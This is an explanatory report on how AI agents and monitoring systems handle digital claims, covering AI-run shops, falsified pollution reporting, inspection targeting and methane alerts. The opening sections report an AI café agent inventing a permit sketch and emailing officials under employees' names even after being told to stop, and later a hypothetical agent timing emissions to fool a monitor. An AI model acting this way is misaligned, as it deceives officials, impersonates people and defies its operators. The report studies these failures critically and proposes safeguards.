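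After the switch to GPT-5.5, a barista told Nextgov/FCW that Mona had begun to ask how much of everything the café had, down to the box. These questions could bring the records closer to what was on the shelves if the baristas counted the stock, but accurate records would help only if Mona then placed the orders. On the day of the visit, most of the menu was unavailable and Mona had ordered no cinnamon buns.

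Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that fees for the AI model often matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

### The sketch for the police

Mona needed a police permit to put tables outside and applied through the police's online service. Mona attached a sketch it had generated, although it had never seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona eventually got the permit. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Andon Labs' account.

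A digital sketch for outdoor seating is a claim about where the tables will stand and how much pavement they will leave free. If the police had accepted an inaccurate sketch, the error might have gone unnoticed until someone with a pram or a wheelchair could not get past.

The police review worked because nobody was supposed to put tables out until the police had approved the plan. A bad sketch therefore caused only a delay. Nobody reviewed the egg order beforehand, and the supplier delivered the eggs.

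The reliability of the review is less clear, because Andon Labs' account does not give the police's reason for rejecting the sketch. An officer who compared it with a map or knew the street would also have caught a neat, plausible drawing with the wrong measurements. But if the officer rejected it because it looked crude or lacked required details, a better image generator could make the application look more trustworthy and get a false sketch approved, even though no one had looked at the pavement.

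The police service also did not require BankID, the electronic identification that people in Sweden use to sign documents online. If it had, Mona would have needed a person to sign, and that person would have had a reason to look at the sketch first, even though BankID itself provides no information about the street.

The police did most of the work of checking the application. An officer had to read it, find the problem, send it back and deal with the revised version. Mona could produce another sketch with almost no effort, although the café had to wait longer for its tables. A barista could have measured the pavement and taken a photograph in perhaps ten minutes.

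One faulty application is a minor nuisance, but agents can produce many, and 1,000 of them would take about 333 hours of police time if each took an officer 20 minutes. Businesses would have little reason to check their drawings first as long as the police checked them for free. The police could charge for resubmissions, or require a named person to confirm having measured the site.

### Costs for people outside the trials

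Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees. It reasoned that officials would respond faster to a human name. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did so again under another employee's name.

An official who receives such an email will assume that the named person vouches for its contents. If a statement in it is false, that person may have to answer for something they never wrote. The official would be unlikely to notice, because the email came from the right business and named a real employee.

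The repeated offence suggests that instructing Mona was the wrong remedy. Mona may have forgotten the instruction or applied it only to the first name. The email system could instead add a fixed line to every message stating that an AI agent wrote it, and block messages signed with an employee's name. Neither measure would depend on Mona remembering the correction.

Suppliers also had to deal with the agent's mistakes. Andon Labs reports that Mona often sent them several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change an order. Suppliers can charge for changes or drop a difficult customer, but the police and the licensing department have to deal with every applicant.

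Other people learned only partway through that they were dealing with an AI. Luna left this out of its job advertisements because it might deter good applicants, and sometimes mentioned it in interviews only when asked. The painter of the San Francisco mural finished the job but objected to being part of an experiment for the benefit of the lab and its investors. Mona's advertisement in Stockholm, by contrast, said in its first line that an AI was doing the hiring, and about 30 people still applied.

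Willison thinks it is unethical to run experiments that take up people's time without their consent. He wants a human to stay involved in any outgoing action that affects others. Andon Labs argues that the café exists to reveal how agents fail before companies let them operate without oversight, and a person who corrected every email might hide some of those failures.

These aims conflict less than they seem to. Andon Labs could let Mona write without restrictions, save every draft and require a person's approval only for messages to public authorities. The invented sketch and the false signatures would still appear in the drafts, so the lab would learn almost as much. It would not learn how officials respond, but it could ask an authority to take part in a test.

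### How much the trials can show

Each trial followed one business, or one small chain of vending machines, with no comparison group. Many new cafés run by people also lose money, so Mona's losses don't show that it did worse than a human manager would have with the same lease and budget. The change from Gemini to GPT-5.5 doesn't allow a clean comparison of the two models either, because GPT-5.5 took over a café that already had suppliers and staff and was still dealing with the results of early decisions.

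Andon Labs used a better method for one decision, replaying the situation that led to the dismissal with seven AI models. It could test the seating permit application the same way, without sending the results to the police. It would give each model the same lease and application form 100 times and count how often the model requests a photograph before drawing the street.

Most of the information comes from the organisers, who choose which stories to publish. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, calls the San Francisco shop a marketing tool for Andon Labs, and funny mistakes attract attention. The published mistakes also aren't enough to calculate an error rate. Luna's post mentions "dozens" of decisions a day. At 24 a day, Luna would have made 3,600 decisions in 150 days, and 20 known errors would be about 0.6% of the total. The true rate could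 be much higher, because nobody has published a check of the other decisions.

Human support makes the trials look safer than unsupervised agents would be. World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元* cites Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund, who told the San Francisco Standard that people always oversee high-risk decisions. According to etailment, the lab also stepped in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless employees watched for violations themselves. Few small businesses that buy an agent would have a research team to supervise it.

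Better memory and tools would probably remove many of the failures. A list of open orders should prevent most duplicate orders, an equipment list might have prevented the egg order, and a calendar reminder could have kept the attendance policy in use. The improvement in Project Vend's second phase makes this more plausible. But memory alone would not have exposed the forged board resolution. Claudius could only have checked it with someone who knew who ran the business. Mona had no record of the street, so someone had to go outside and measure it.

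## Field studies of false reporting in environmental monitoring

Few companies know how many of the scans and stock records their agents use are false. The evidence on pollution is better, because researchers have measured the same outlets, chimneys and city air again and compared the results with the official figures. None of these studies involved AI agents, and the figures came from auditors, officials and instruments. But an agent that processes compliance reports reads the same kind of figures, so it starts with the same errors.

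### Auditors who work for the polluter

In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced yearly pollution audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visits each plant in three seasons, measures pollutants in its air and water, and sends a report to the state regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

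In the audit system that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, plants chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, then about $800. Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

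The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that began in 2009 and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly picked about half of the plants for a new system and left the rest in the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants at the same spot, without notice and typically ten days after the auditor. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

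Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the old system. For airborne particles from boiler chimneys, auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found only 41% within it. The auditors reported values between three-quarters of the limit and the limit in 73% of cases, compared with 19% in the back-checks. An auditor who makes up a number has good reason to choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low.

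The results for all pollutants were less extreme:

| Readings within the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | about 85% | about 56% | 29 points |
| New system | about 67% | about 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported fewer passes at the plants where the new rules applied, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones doesn't explain the drop.

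### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, almost entirely because of cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

These results are consistent because the dirtiest plants made the cuts in pollution, and many of them presumably stayed above the limit. They had the most to fear from an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant slightly over the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for readings more than ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

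The size of the reduction is less certain than the drop in false passes. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings were real, because those plants had a record of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

The experiment's main weakness is that it tested all the reforms together, so it can't show which of them mattered. The accuracy bonus may have, because auditors under the new system suddenly reported higher pollution when it began, although other changes at the start of the second year could have contributed. Higher pay alone would probably have achieved little, because an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money and still invent the figures. A company that back-checks its suppliers' inspectors but still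 lets the suppliers hire them would be using only some of the reforms, and the experiment gives no evidence of how well that works.

Two years is also a short time, and the back-checkers could start colluding with the auditors later. The researchers put the cost of the reforms at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300, but they call these figures tentative.

If an agent had sorted 1,000 readings under the old system, about 443 would actually have been above the limit, but the reports would have shown only about 155. The agent could not have identified the rest by reading the reports more carefully. It could have noticed the cluster of readings just below the limit, which is good evidence that some auditors were making up numbers but doesn't show which plants were over the limit. An AI model trained on these reports to recognize normal readings might even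 have flagged the honest auditors, because high readings were so rare.

### Taking people out of the measurement

If auditors invent numbers, one remedy is to have instruments send their readings directly to whoever needs them. China did this for city air. Local officials had reported on the air in their own cities, and the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022) says that an automatic programme introduced in 2014 showed how much they had under-reported pollution.

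Cities automated their reporting on different days. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) looked for a sudden change in reported PM10 (particles up to ten micrometres across) around each of those days. Changing how a city reports pollution doesn't make its air dirtier, so a jump in the figures probably comes from the reporting. Across 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the new figures are right, the old ones were about 26% too low.

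After automation, people also searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that false reports of clean air had kept some of them from protecting themselves. In the working-paper version, Greenstone and colleagues report that under-reporting was greater in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air.

The jump alone can't show how much of the old error was deliberate. New equipment may give higher readings even if everyone is honest, and poorer cities may have had worse equipment. The link with dirty air fits deliberate under-reporting better, because officials in cities with dirtier air had more to hide.

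The 26% figure also depends on the automatic stations being accurate. One way to test a station is to compare it with another that the city doesn't control. *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs for local VS US* (2021), a Phys.org report, describes a study in which Jesse Turiel and Robert Kaufmann found statistically significant differences between readings from local government stations and those from stations at US embassies and consulates. Such a difference is a reason to investigate, but accurate stations on different streets can also give different readings.

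### Inside a chimney monitor

Factories and power stations use a similar technology called continuous emissions monitoring. In a common design, a probe draws a little gas from the chimney, an analyser measures how much of each pollutant it contains, and a computer averages the readings and sends them to the operator or regulator. From the end of 2013, China required 14,410 firms to upload their hourly readings to public websites. People can't simply make up the readings, because they aren't written down by hand, but people still decide where to put the probe, how to set the analyser and when to switch it off.

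Technicians calibrate an analyser by feeding it gas of a known concentration. Suppose the label on the cylinder says 100 milligrams per cubic metre, but the gas inside has 125. Once a technician has set the analyser to show 100 for this gas, all its readings will be a fifth too low. A plant that emits 60 will appear to emit 48 and pass a limit of 50. The supplier may have mislabelled the cylinder by accident, and the calibration record will show no error.

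The position of the probe matters because outside air can leak into the chimney and dilute the gas. If a quarter of what reaches the probe is clean air, the reading falls by a quarter, even though the plant emits as much as before. An oxygen sensor can detect the dilution because fresh air contains more oxygen than chimney gas. It won't help if the pollution leaves through another chimney that has no instrument.

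Gaps in the data are harder to judge, because instruments need maintenance. Suppose a plant emits 40 milligrams for 20 hours and 200 for the four hours when its pollution controls are broken. Its true average for the day is 67. If the monitor is also off during those four hours and the regulator averages the remaining readings, the result is 40. A rule that fills each gap with the plant's highest recent reading removes the advantage of switching the monitor off, but it penalises a plant whose monitor really broke on a clean day.

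Tampering can be as simple as feeding clean air to the probe or changing a conversion factor in the software. A digital signature wouldn't expose either trick, because it proves only which analyser sent the reading.

An agent that receives only hourly averages can't distinguish any of these cases from a clean plant. Calibration records and explanations for gaps would help, but they come from the operator too. Evidence from another company may be more useful. Many power stations use limestone to remove sulphur from their chimney gas, so an agent could compare the readings with the limestone supplier's deliveries. If a plant burned the same coal and reported half as much sulphur dioxide as before without buying more limestone, someone should visit it.

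### Chimney readings and satellite data

China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide from existing coal power plants on 1 July 2014. The limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most areas, and to 50 in heavily polluted and populous areas, which the government called key regions.

Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, collected chimney readings from 256 plants in four provinces between November 2013 and July 2016. They compared these with satellite measurements of sulphur dioxide within 35 km of a plant, which the plant could not manipulate. Because a satellite can't separate the emissions of neighbouring plants, this comparison covers only 35 plants that each had at least half of the power capacity in their area.

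| Change in sulphur dioxide after the deadline | Chimney monitors | Satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Other regions (new limit 200) | −28% | −19% |
| Key regions (new limit 50) | −40% | about 0% |

(The paper gives these changes in log points, which make large falls look bigger. The table converts them to percentages.)

The satellite should show a smaller fall than the chimney monitors because it also picks up sulphur dioxide from other sources. Outside the key regions, the two measurements fell by almost the same amount when the researchers kept only plants that accounted for at least 70% of local capacity, which makes it more likely that those plants really became cleaner. In key regions, the monitors recorded a larger fall, but the satellite recorded none.

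Karplus and colleagues consider falsified or selectively omitted data a plausible explanation. They also found a suspicious pattern around gaps in the data. The gaps lasted 19 days on average, and firms blamed them on faulty pollution controls. Afterward, plants in key regions reported much better compliance, while plants elsewhere reported little change. Successful repairs could explain this, but it isn't obvious why they would work so much better in key regions.

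Another possibility is that plants moved production to dirtier boilers that had no monitors. Every reading could then be correct, and the record would still make the plants look cleaner than they were.

The evidence from key regions is limited. They supplied only 190 of the 901 monthly observations in the comparison, because most plants there have large neighbours. The 40% fall in chimney readings is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 62%. If the true fall was near the lower end, the satellite could have missed it.

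Many plants also reported their own violations. In key regions, the share of hourly readings within the limit dropped from 100% to around 50% after the deadline, and nearly half of the plants there still did not comply in June 2016. If every operator had been faking data, reported compliance would have been higher. Karplus and colleagues conclude that manipulation was far from universal but may have increased where compliance was expensive or difficult.

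They also point out that penalties for falsifying data had historically been lower than penalties for exceeding the limit. Suppose a plant is fined $100,000 for a violation it reports, but $30,000 instead if an inspector catches it hiding the violation. Hiding it is then cheaper even if the inspector catches the plant every time.

### Accurate readings on predictable days

A record can also mislead when nobody has tampered with the instrument or the data. For decades, many American monitoring sites measured particles in outdoor air only once every six days, because a technician had to collect each filter by hand. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the dates a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days.

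The satellite recorded 1.6% less particle pollution around sites on the six-day schedule on monitored days than on other days. Differences between weekdays and weekends can't explain this gap, because a six-day cycle falls equally often on each day of the week. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution had been close to the legal limit, and it almost vanished when the county's air had been good. Sites that measured every day showed no such pattern, and the gap disappeared when a six-day monitor closed.

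Local governments may have contributed. In 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue an air quality warning on a monitored day. Officials use these warnings to ask residents to pollute less, which is useful on any day with bad air but improves a county's official record only if a monitor is running. Counties with many wood product manufacturers were also more likely to have large gaps. These factories often run below full capacity, so they can probably move work to another day more easily than a power station.

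The satellite passes over at about 10:30 a.m. and measures the whole column of air below it, so its readings only partly reflect what people breathe during the day. They also can't show who cut pollution, so Zou's study is strong evidence that the monitored days were unrepresentative but much weaker evidence that any particular factory or official arranged this.

An agent that treated the monitored days as typical would underestimate the pollution, even if it compared every figure in this record with the original filter and found no errors.

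According to EPA figures from 1993, a site cost about $21,000 a year with measurements every six days and $41,000 with daily ones. Switching the roughly 600 sites on the six-day schedule to daily monitoring would have cost an extra $12 million a year, which was affordable.

### Missing days and live data

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later examined the same problem for the years 2014 to 2020. It found that fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on days without scheduled measurements at sites that measured every third day. The result for sites that measured every sixth day, the kind Zou studied, was inconclusive.

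Pollution was also about 4% higher on days when daily sites reported no data. Daily sites have no scheduled days off, so these gaps occur when a monitor breaks, needs maintenance or produces no valid reading. A local agency could schedule maintenance for a day when it expects smog, but heavy smoke might also disable a monitor. The Inspector General's office found no improper use of the codes that explain missing readings, and it did not accuse any specific site of cheating.

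The rules leave room for such choices. A site generally needs readings for only 75% of its scheduled days, so a daily site can miss about 91 days a year. The local agency picks a reason for each missing reading from a list of 143 codes, some of which are for other remarks about the data. During a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, EPA staff looked closely at about 20 data points. The EPA Office of Inspector General estimates that the Bay Area agency would submit 446,004 data points for fine particles alone in three years, including 2,964 codes for missing readings.

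An agent would be well suited to comparing all 2,964 missing readings with satellite data and listing the sites that tend to go offline on polluted days. The EPA agreed to introduce a screening tool for fine particles by January 2026 and stopped publishing the monitoring calendar in December 2024. It also said its own analyses did not support the Inspector General's findings, but it did not share them, so outsiders can't judge the objection.

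The Inspector General's report also describes how a company could use monitoring data to avoid detection. In 2017, the Texas environmental regulator gave a company readings from an air monitor at five-minute intervals. According to a news organisation cited in the report, the company allegedly used them to change its emissions so that a nearby monitor would record less pollution. Oklahoma had given another of the company's plants similar access and withdrew it after receiving a similar allegation. The allegations are unproven and concern the timing of emissions, not the falsification of readings.

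An AI agent could do the same thing without being told to cheat. Suppose a plant gives an agent the live data and tells it to keep the nearby monitor's readings below the limit at the lowest cost. The agent could meet that goal by cutting emissions only when the wind blows towards the monitor. The operator could prevent this by basing the goal on what leaves the chimney and not giving the agent the outdoor readings.

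### Does automation end false reporting?

The strongest evidence for automation is the lasting 35% rise in China's reported pollution. If cities had quickly found ways to manipulate the new stations, the figures should have drifted back down. The main evidence against automation is the chimney readings, which also came from automatic monitors but disagreed with the satellite data where the limits were strictest.

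One likely reason for the difference is who controlled the measurements. A power plant in China operates the monitor in its own chimney, so its staff can reach the probe, the calibration gas and the off switch every day. In Gujarat, people still took the measurements, but the plants no longer controlled who took them or who paid, and false passes fell by 80%. Taking control away from the party with a reason to misreport may matter more than replacing people with machines.

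Automation can still make cheating harder. An auditor can invent a year of readings in an hour, while someone who tampers with a monitor has to leave a false setting or a diluted sample in place, where an inspector may find it. But if the tampering goes unnoticed, it falsifies every later reading without further work, and the continuous data may look more trustworthy than an auditor's three visits a year.

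Connecting agents to the monitors could also increase the incentive to tamper. At present, a high reading may lead to a warning letter months later. If an agent stops the plant as soon as a reading exceeds the limit, the operator loses a day's production. As in the inspection game, when operators gain more from cheating, deterring them takes more checks or higher penalties. A regulator that speeds up its response without adding checks may therefore get more falsified data.

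The agent could ask for a physical check before it orders a shutdown, unless the reading suggests immediate danger. It also needs checks on plants with good readings, since almost all the errors in these studies made pollution look lower than it was. A technician who arrives unannounced with her own analyser and test gas can catch a wrong calibration, a diluted sample or an altered setting, but not a plant that turns on its pollution controls when she reaches the gate.

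## Studies of how inspections are chosen, scheduled and triggered by alerts

A technician with her own analyser can expose a faulty chimney monitor only if her agency sends her to the right plant, and most agencies can visit few of the sites they oversee. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) covers about 8 million workplaces and has the resources to visit fewer than 1% of them each year, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024).

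Agencies rely on digital claims to decide where to inspect. Some describe the past, such as a plant's inspection record, and software can combine these into a risk score. Others are alerts about something that seems to be happening now, such as a complaint or a satellite image of leaking gas.

### Ten plants and three inspections

Predictive targeting means using past data to estimate each site's chance of breaking the rules, then visiting the sites with the highest estimates. For example, an agency that oversees ten plants and has the budget for three inspections this year would visit the three plants with the highest estimates.

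| Plant | Risk score | Breaking the rules? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Yes | Caught |
| B | 70% | Yes | Caught |
| C | 55% | No | Visited, nothing found |
| D | 40% | No | Not visited |
| E | 35% | Yes | Missed |
| F | 25% | No | Not visited |
| G | 20% | No | Not visited |
| H | 10% | No | Not visited |
| I | 10% | No | Not visited |
| J | 5% | Yes | Missed |

The agency catches two of the four violators. Three random visits would catch 1.2 on average, so the scores help a lot, but half of the violators still go undetected. The agency's own statistics would look excellent, because two of its three visits found a violation.

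The agency misses E and J for different reasons. E's score may be sound, since about a third of plants with a score of 35% should turn out to be violators. The agency would have caught E with two more inspections. J may have a low score because it files false reports and no inspector has ever been there. If the agency followed the scores, it would visit every other plant before J.

### How much targeting could gain

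Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018), in *Machine Learning for Environmental Monitoring*, trained a model on past water-pollution inspections in the United States to predict which facilities would fail. They estimated that inspectors who visited the riskiest facilities could expect to find more than seven times as many violations as under current practice.

The gain fell to about double under realistic constraints. One was a minimum chance of inspection for every facility, because a plant that knows its score is low could otherwise pollute without fear of a visit. Another was a separate inspection budget for each state, so a state with many risky plants can't borrow inspectors from a state with few.

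Both figures are estimates from past data, and no agency had tried the plan. They also depend on the model working for facilities that inspectors had rarely chosen to visit. Brooks told Stanford News (2018) that the model was a starting point and that more detail on the costs and benefits of different inspections and violations could improve it. A simple count of violations can give a minor lapse the same weight as a toxic discharge.

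*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) uses better data, because OSHA had allocated some of its inspections at random. The workplaces that by chance were not selected show what would have happened without an inspection. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. That implies about 27 serious injuries per workplace over those five years without an inspection, so these were dangerous places to work.

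Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to identify the workplaces OSHA should have inspected. They estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most. Choosing those with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well.

These two rules can pick different sites. A sawmill with 40 expected injuries may already follow all the advice an inspector would give, while a warehouse with 20 could halve that number by repairing its forklifts. The simpler rule works almost as well, which helps agencies because injuries are easier to predict than the effect of a visit.

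The 9% reduction comes from randomly allocated inspections, but the doubling is calculated for inspection choices OSHA never made. Both depend on injury figures that employers report. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* argues that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that follow the rules and misses firms whose rates are low because they report inaccurately. An employer who hides injuries makes an inspection less likely, much as plant J does.

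Chicago put a predictive model into use in 2015. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019) explains that the city used it to decide the order of routine inspections at more than 15,000 food businesses. In a simulation on past data, inspections in the model's order found restaurants with critical violations seven days earlier on average. The first half of the inspections found 69% of them, compared with an expected 50% in a random order.

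A week is a modest gain, but the design is safer than a system used to decide which restaurants are inspected at all, because a restaurant with a misleadingly low score still gets its routine inspection later.

### Sites that yield no data

Inspections also produce the data for the next round of scores. In the ten-plant example, the agency learns about A, B and C this year but learns nothing about J. If it retrains its model on the results, A and B keep their high scores and J keeps its low one. The model may then look more accurate every year, because the agency tests it only where it already expects violations.

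*Detecting Environmental Violations with Satellite Imagery in Near Real Time* (2022) notes that inspectors are supposed to visit major facilities with US Clean Water Act permits every two years and minor ones every five, but never visit many of them.

The simplest remedy is to choose some visits at random. Suppose the agency inspects A and B but picks the third plant at random from the other eight. According to the scores, it should then find 1.75 violations a year instead of 2.05, but it has a one in eight chance of inspecting J each year. If inspectors on these random visits keep finding violations at plants with scores of 5% or 10%, the agency also learns that its scores are wrong.

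Complaints can reveal problems at sites that nobody has inspected, but they can be hard to verify and may miss problems too. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to compare events with a plant's permit. It cites a national Chinese dataset in which inspectors could not verify about a quarter of complaints. Some of these may have been true, since a smell can disappear before the inspector arrives. The number of complaints also varied with local income and internet access, so a district with few complaints may still be polluted.

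The system therefore treats complaints as background information, not as proven violations. Chicago took a similar precaution by training its model only on routine inspections.

Satellite data, which contradicted readings from some of China's chimney monitors, can also cover sites that inspectors never visit. *Detecting Environmental Violations with Satellite Imagery in Near Real Time* used satellite images to look for livestock farms in Wisconsin that spread manure in winter, which the state generally bans. The practice was common, more so than the publicly reported exemptions would suggest. The paper proposes combining these detections with a farm's size, permit and distance from water to decide which farms to visit. An inspector would still need to check for an exemption, because legal and illegal spreading look the same from space.

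### Why the order of visits matters

Once an agency has chosen its sites, a manager or software has to put them in order. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections at restaurants and other food businesses to study how this order affects what inspectors write down.

Inspectors recorded fewer violations as the day went on, and even fewer when an inspection could make them finish late. They recorded more violations at a business if the previous one they inspected had many violations or a worsening record. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the version published later, found that deterioration at the previous site had a stronger effect than improvement.

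Ibanez and Toffel mostly attribute the missing citations to tired or hurried inspectors overlooking violations. They estimate that inspectors would record 11% more violations if agencies eliminated the time-of-day effects and doubled the effect of a bad previous inspection. This estimate is again a calculation from existing schedules, and no agency had tested it.

Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors' schedules could end many violations* (2018) reports a much bolder extrapolation, that Americans could avoid 19 million foodborne illnesses. That would be 40% of the roughly 48 million cases a year that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has long estimated. Such a large reduction is hard to believe, because people also get ill from food they prepare at home, and recording a violation prevents illness only if the business corrects it.

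The effect of order is a problem for software that plans routes. A program that sends inspectors to the riskiest restaurants first sends them there when they are most alert. Suppose two restaurants each have ten violations, and inspectors record 5% fewer at each stop than at the one before. The restaurant they visit first gets ten citations and the one they visit fourth gets 8.6. If the program learns from these results, it will rate the first restaurant as riskier and keep putting it first.

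Software can avoid this by shuffling the order within a day's route, though this adds some driving. It should also store each visit's place in the day so that the next model can correct for it. Who does the inspection matters for the same reason. Chicago's published code included the inspector among the predictors, so a restaurant's score could depend partly on who was assigned to visit it.

### The UN's methane alerts

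Alerts could bring inspectors to a site sooner. Methane, the main component of natural gas, is invisible and warms the planet about 80 times as much as carbon dioxide over 20 years. Satellites can detect large plumes of it from oil and gas sites that an inspector might not visit for years.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) has run its Methane Alert and Response System (MARS) since 2023. AI software and scientists search satellite images for large methane plumes and try to identify the source. UNEP's *MARS Frequently Asked Questions* explains that UNEP then notifies the government directly, and the company where possible. Recipients should find the cause, reply and repair the leak, but UNEP can't force them to.

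Most of UNEP's methane alerts get no response. WAM's *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026) reported in July that UNEP had sent more than 5,000 alerts to 33 countries and that 13% had received a response. OGN News gives earlier response rates of 1% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, so most of the improvement came between those two years.

Response rates differ widely between countries. In July, ten countries responded to at least 80% of their alerts. If that figure and the overall response rate of 13% cover the same alerts, those ten countries received at most about 16% of the total, and most alerts must have gone to countries that rarely respond.

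Business News This Week's *UNEP, nations show real progress on reducing methane emissions* (2026) reports that by November 2026, 13 countries had reached the 80% mark and nine of them had answered every alert. UNEP had also confirmed action on 46 large sources. One leaking site can cause many alerts, so dividing 46 by 5,000 alerts, which gives less than 1%, understates the success rate.

A reply can also be false, for example if a company writes that it has replaced a valve when it hasn't. UNEP can compare the reply with later satellite images, which the company doesn't control. Several clear images are better evidence than one, since a leak that occurs only when workers empty a pipeline may not be happening when the satellite passes.

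Repairs often make commercial sense because a company can sell the gas it stops losing. The low response rate suggests many companies and governments need a stronger reason to act.

### The American super-emitter programme

The EPA designed a programme with legal duties and deadlines. EPA's *Methane Super Emitter Program* sets out the steps:

1. A certified outside organisation detects a release of at least 100 kg of methane an hour with technology the EPA has approved. It has 15 days to send the EPA a notification.
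2. The EPA checks the notification, passes it to the owner or operator of the site and publishes it without naming them.
3. The owner must start an investigation within five days and report the results within 15.
4. The EPA publishes the report and the owner's name. If no report arrives, it intends to publish the name it believes to be correct.

Even if everyone meets these deadlines, 20 days can pass before the owner has to start looking for the leak, not counting the EPA's own review. A leak of 100 kg an hour releases 48 tonnes in 20 days. The programme is much faster than a routine inspection every two years, but too slow to catch a leak that lasts an afternoon.

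The EPA's *Super Emitter Program Form Logic* requires about 98% certainty that the release exceeded the threshold, and the site must be near the plume. An owner who disagrees can claim a "demonstrable error" and attach evidence. The EPA then marks the event as disputed on its public website while it reviews the claim.

A notice doesn't prove that the owner broke a rule. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Super Emitter Program* explains that companies must investigate, but have to fix the source only if it results from equipment failure rather than normal operation. The main effect of a mistaken notice is therefore that the owner has to investigate, much as railway staff had to inspect a bridge in Lancaster because of a fake picture.

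The EPA had more trouble finding the owner than measuring the gas. Its *Extension of Deadlines in Standards of Performance* (2025) says that the few organisations that sent notifications chose not to name an owner, which the rules allowed. EPA staff found it slow and laborious to work out and confirm who owned each site. The agency feared that cheaper satellite detection would bring many more notifications and that its own notices would be out of date by the time they arrived.

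The EPA also described a notice sent in January 2025 to a renewable fuel refinery in Bakersfield, California. A detector had found methane at the refinery, which stood in an oil and gas region, but the EPA did not think the programme was meant for that kind of site. The rules required the agency to pass on any complete notification unless it was reasonably certain that the information was wrong, so it could not withhold an accurate notice just because the notice served no purpose.

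### A programme on hold

In July 2025, the EPA postponed the programme until 22 January 2027, and confirmed the delay in December. On 27 October 2026, it announced a proposal to abolish the programme. Comments are open until 16 December, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Oil and Gas Methane and VOC Regulations* (2026). As of mid-November 2026, the programme is still law but on hold.

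The programme is due to restart only five weeks after the comment period ends. Greenberg Traurig's *EPA’s Second OOOOb/c Proposal* (2026) points out that the proposal contains no regulatory text and may be the first of several stages, so the EPA may need to postpone the programme again before it can abolish it.

The EPA now argues that other rules should prevent most large leaks and that parts of the programme, including the certification of outside monitors, lack a sufficient legal basis. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, notes that the same proposal might weaken some of those rules. Paasha Mahdavi, a political scientist who studies the oil industry, told KJZZ that the government would find it harder to spot large leaks without outside help (*Trump administration wants to remove regulations on a super planet-heating gas*, 2026).

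The legal objection is for courts to settle, but the practical problems look fixable. The EPA could require every notification to name the likely owner and let its staff reject irrelevant ones. A critic of the delay complained that the agency was relying on speculation and isolated incidents, and the Bakersfield notice is a single case. The EPA says anyone can still send it information about a leak at any time, but an owner who hears about a leak this way wouldn't be bound by the programme's five-day deadline to investigate.

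### Embargoes in the Amazon

Brazil's national space research institute, INPE, runs a system called DETER that uses satellite images to look for new clearings in the Amazon and sends alerts to Ibama, the federal environmental agency. Ibama can send inspectors to fine the people responsible and embargo the cleared area, which bans use of the land. It can also impose an embargo remotely by comparing satellite images with land registers and clearing permits.

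An embargo forbids the owner from farming the cleared area. Ibama publishes its embargoes, so banks can refuse loans and slaughterhouses can refuse cattle from the land. The satellite image therefore has a physical effect even if no inspector visits the farm.

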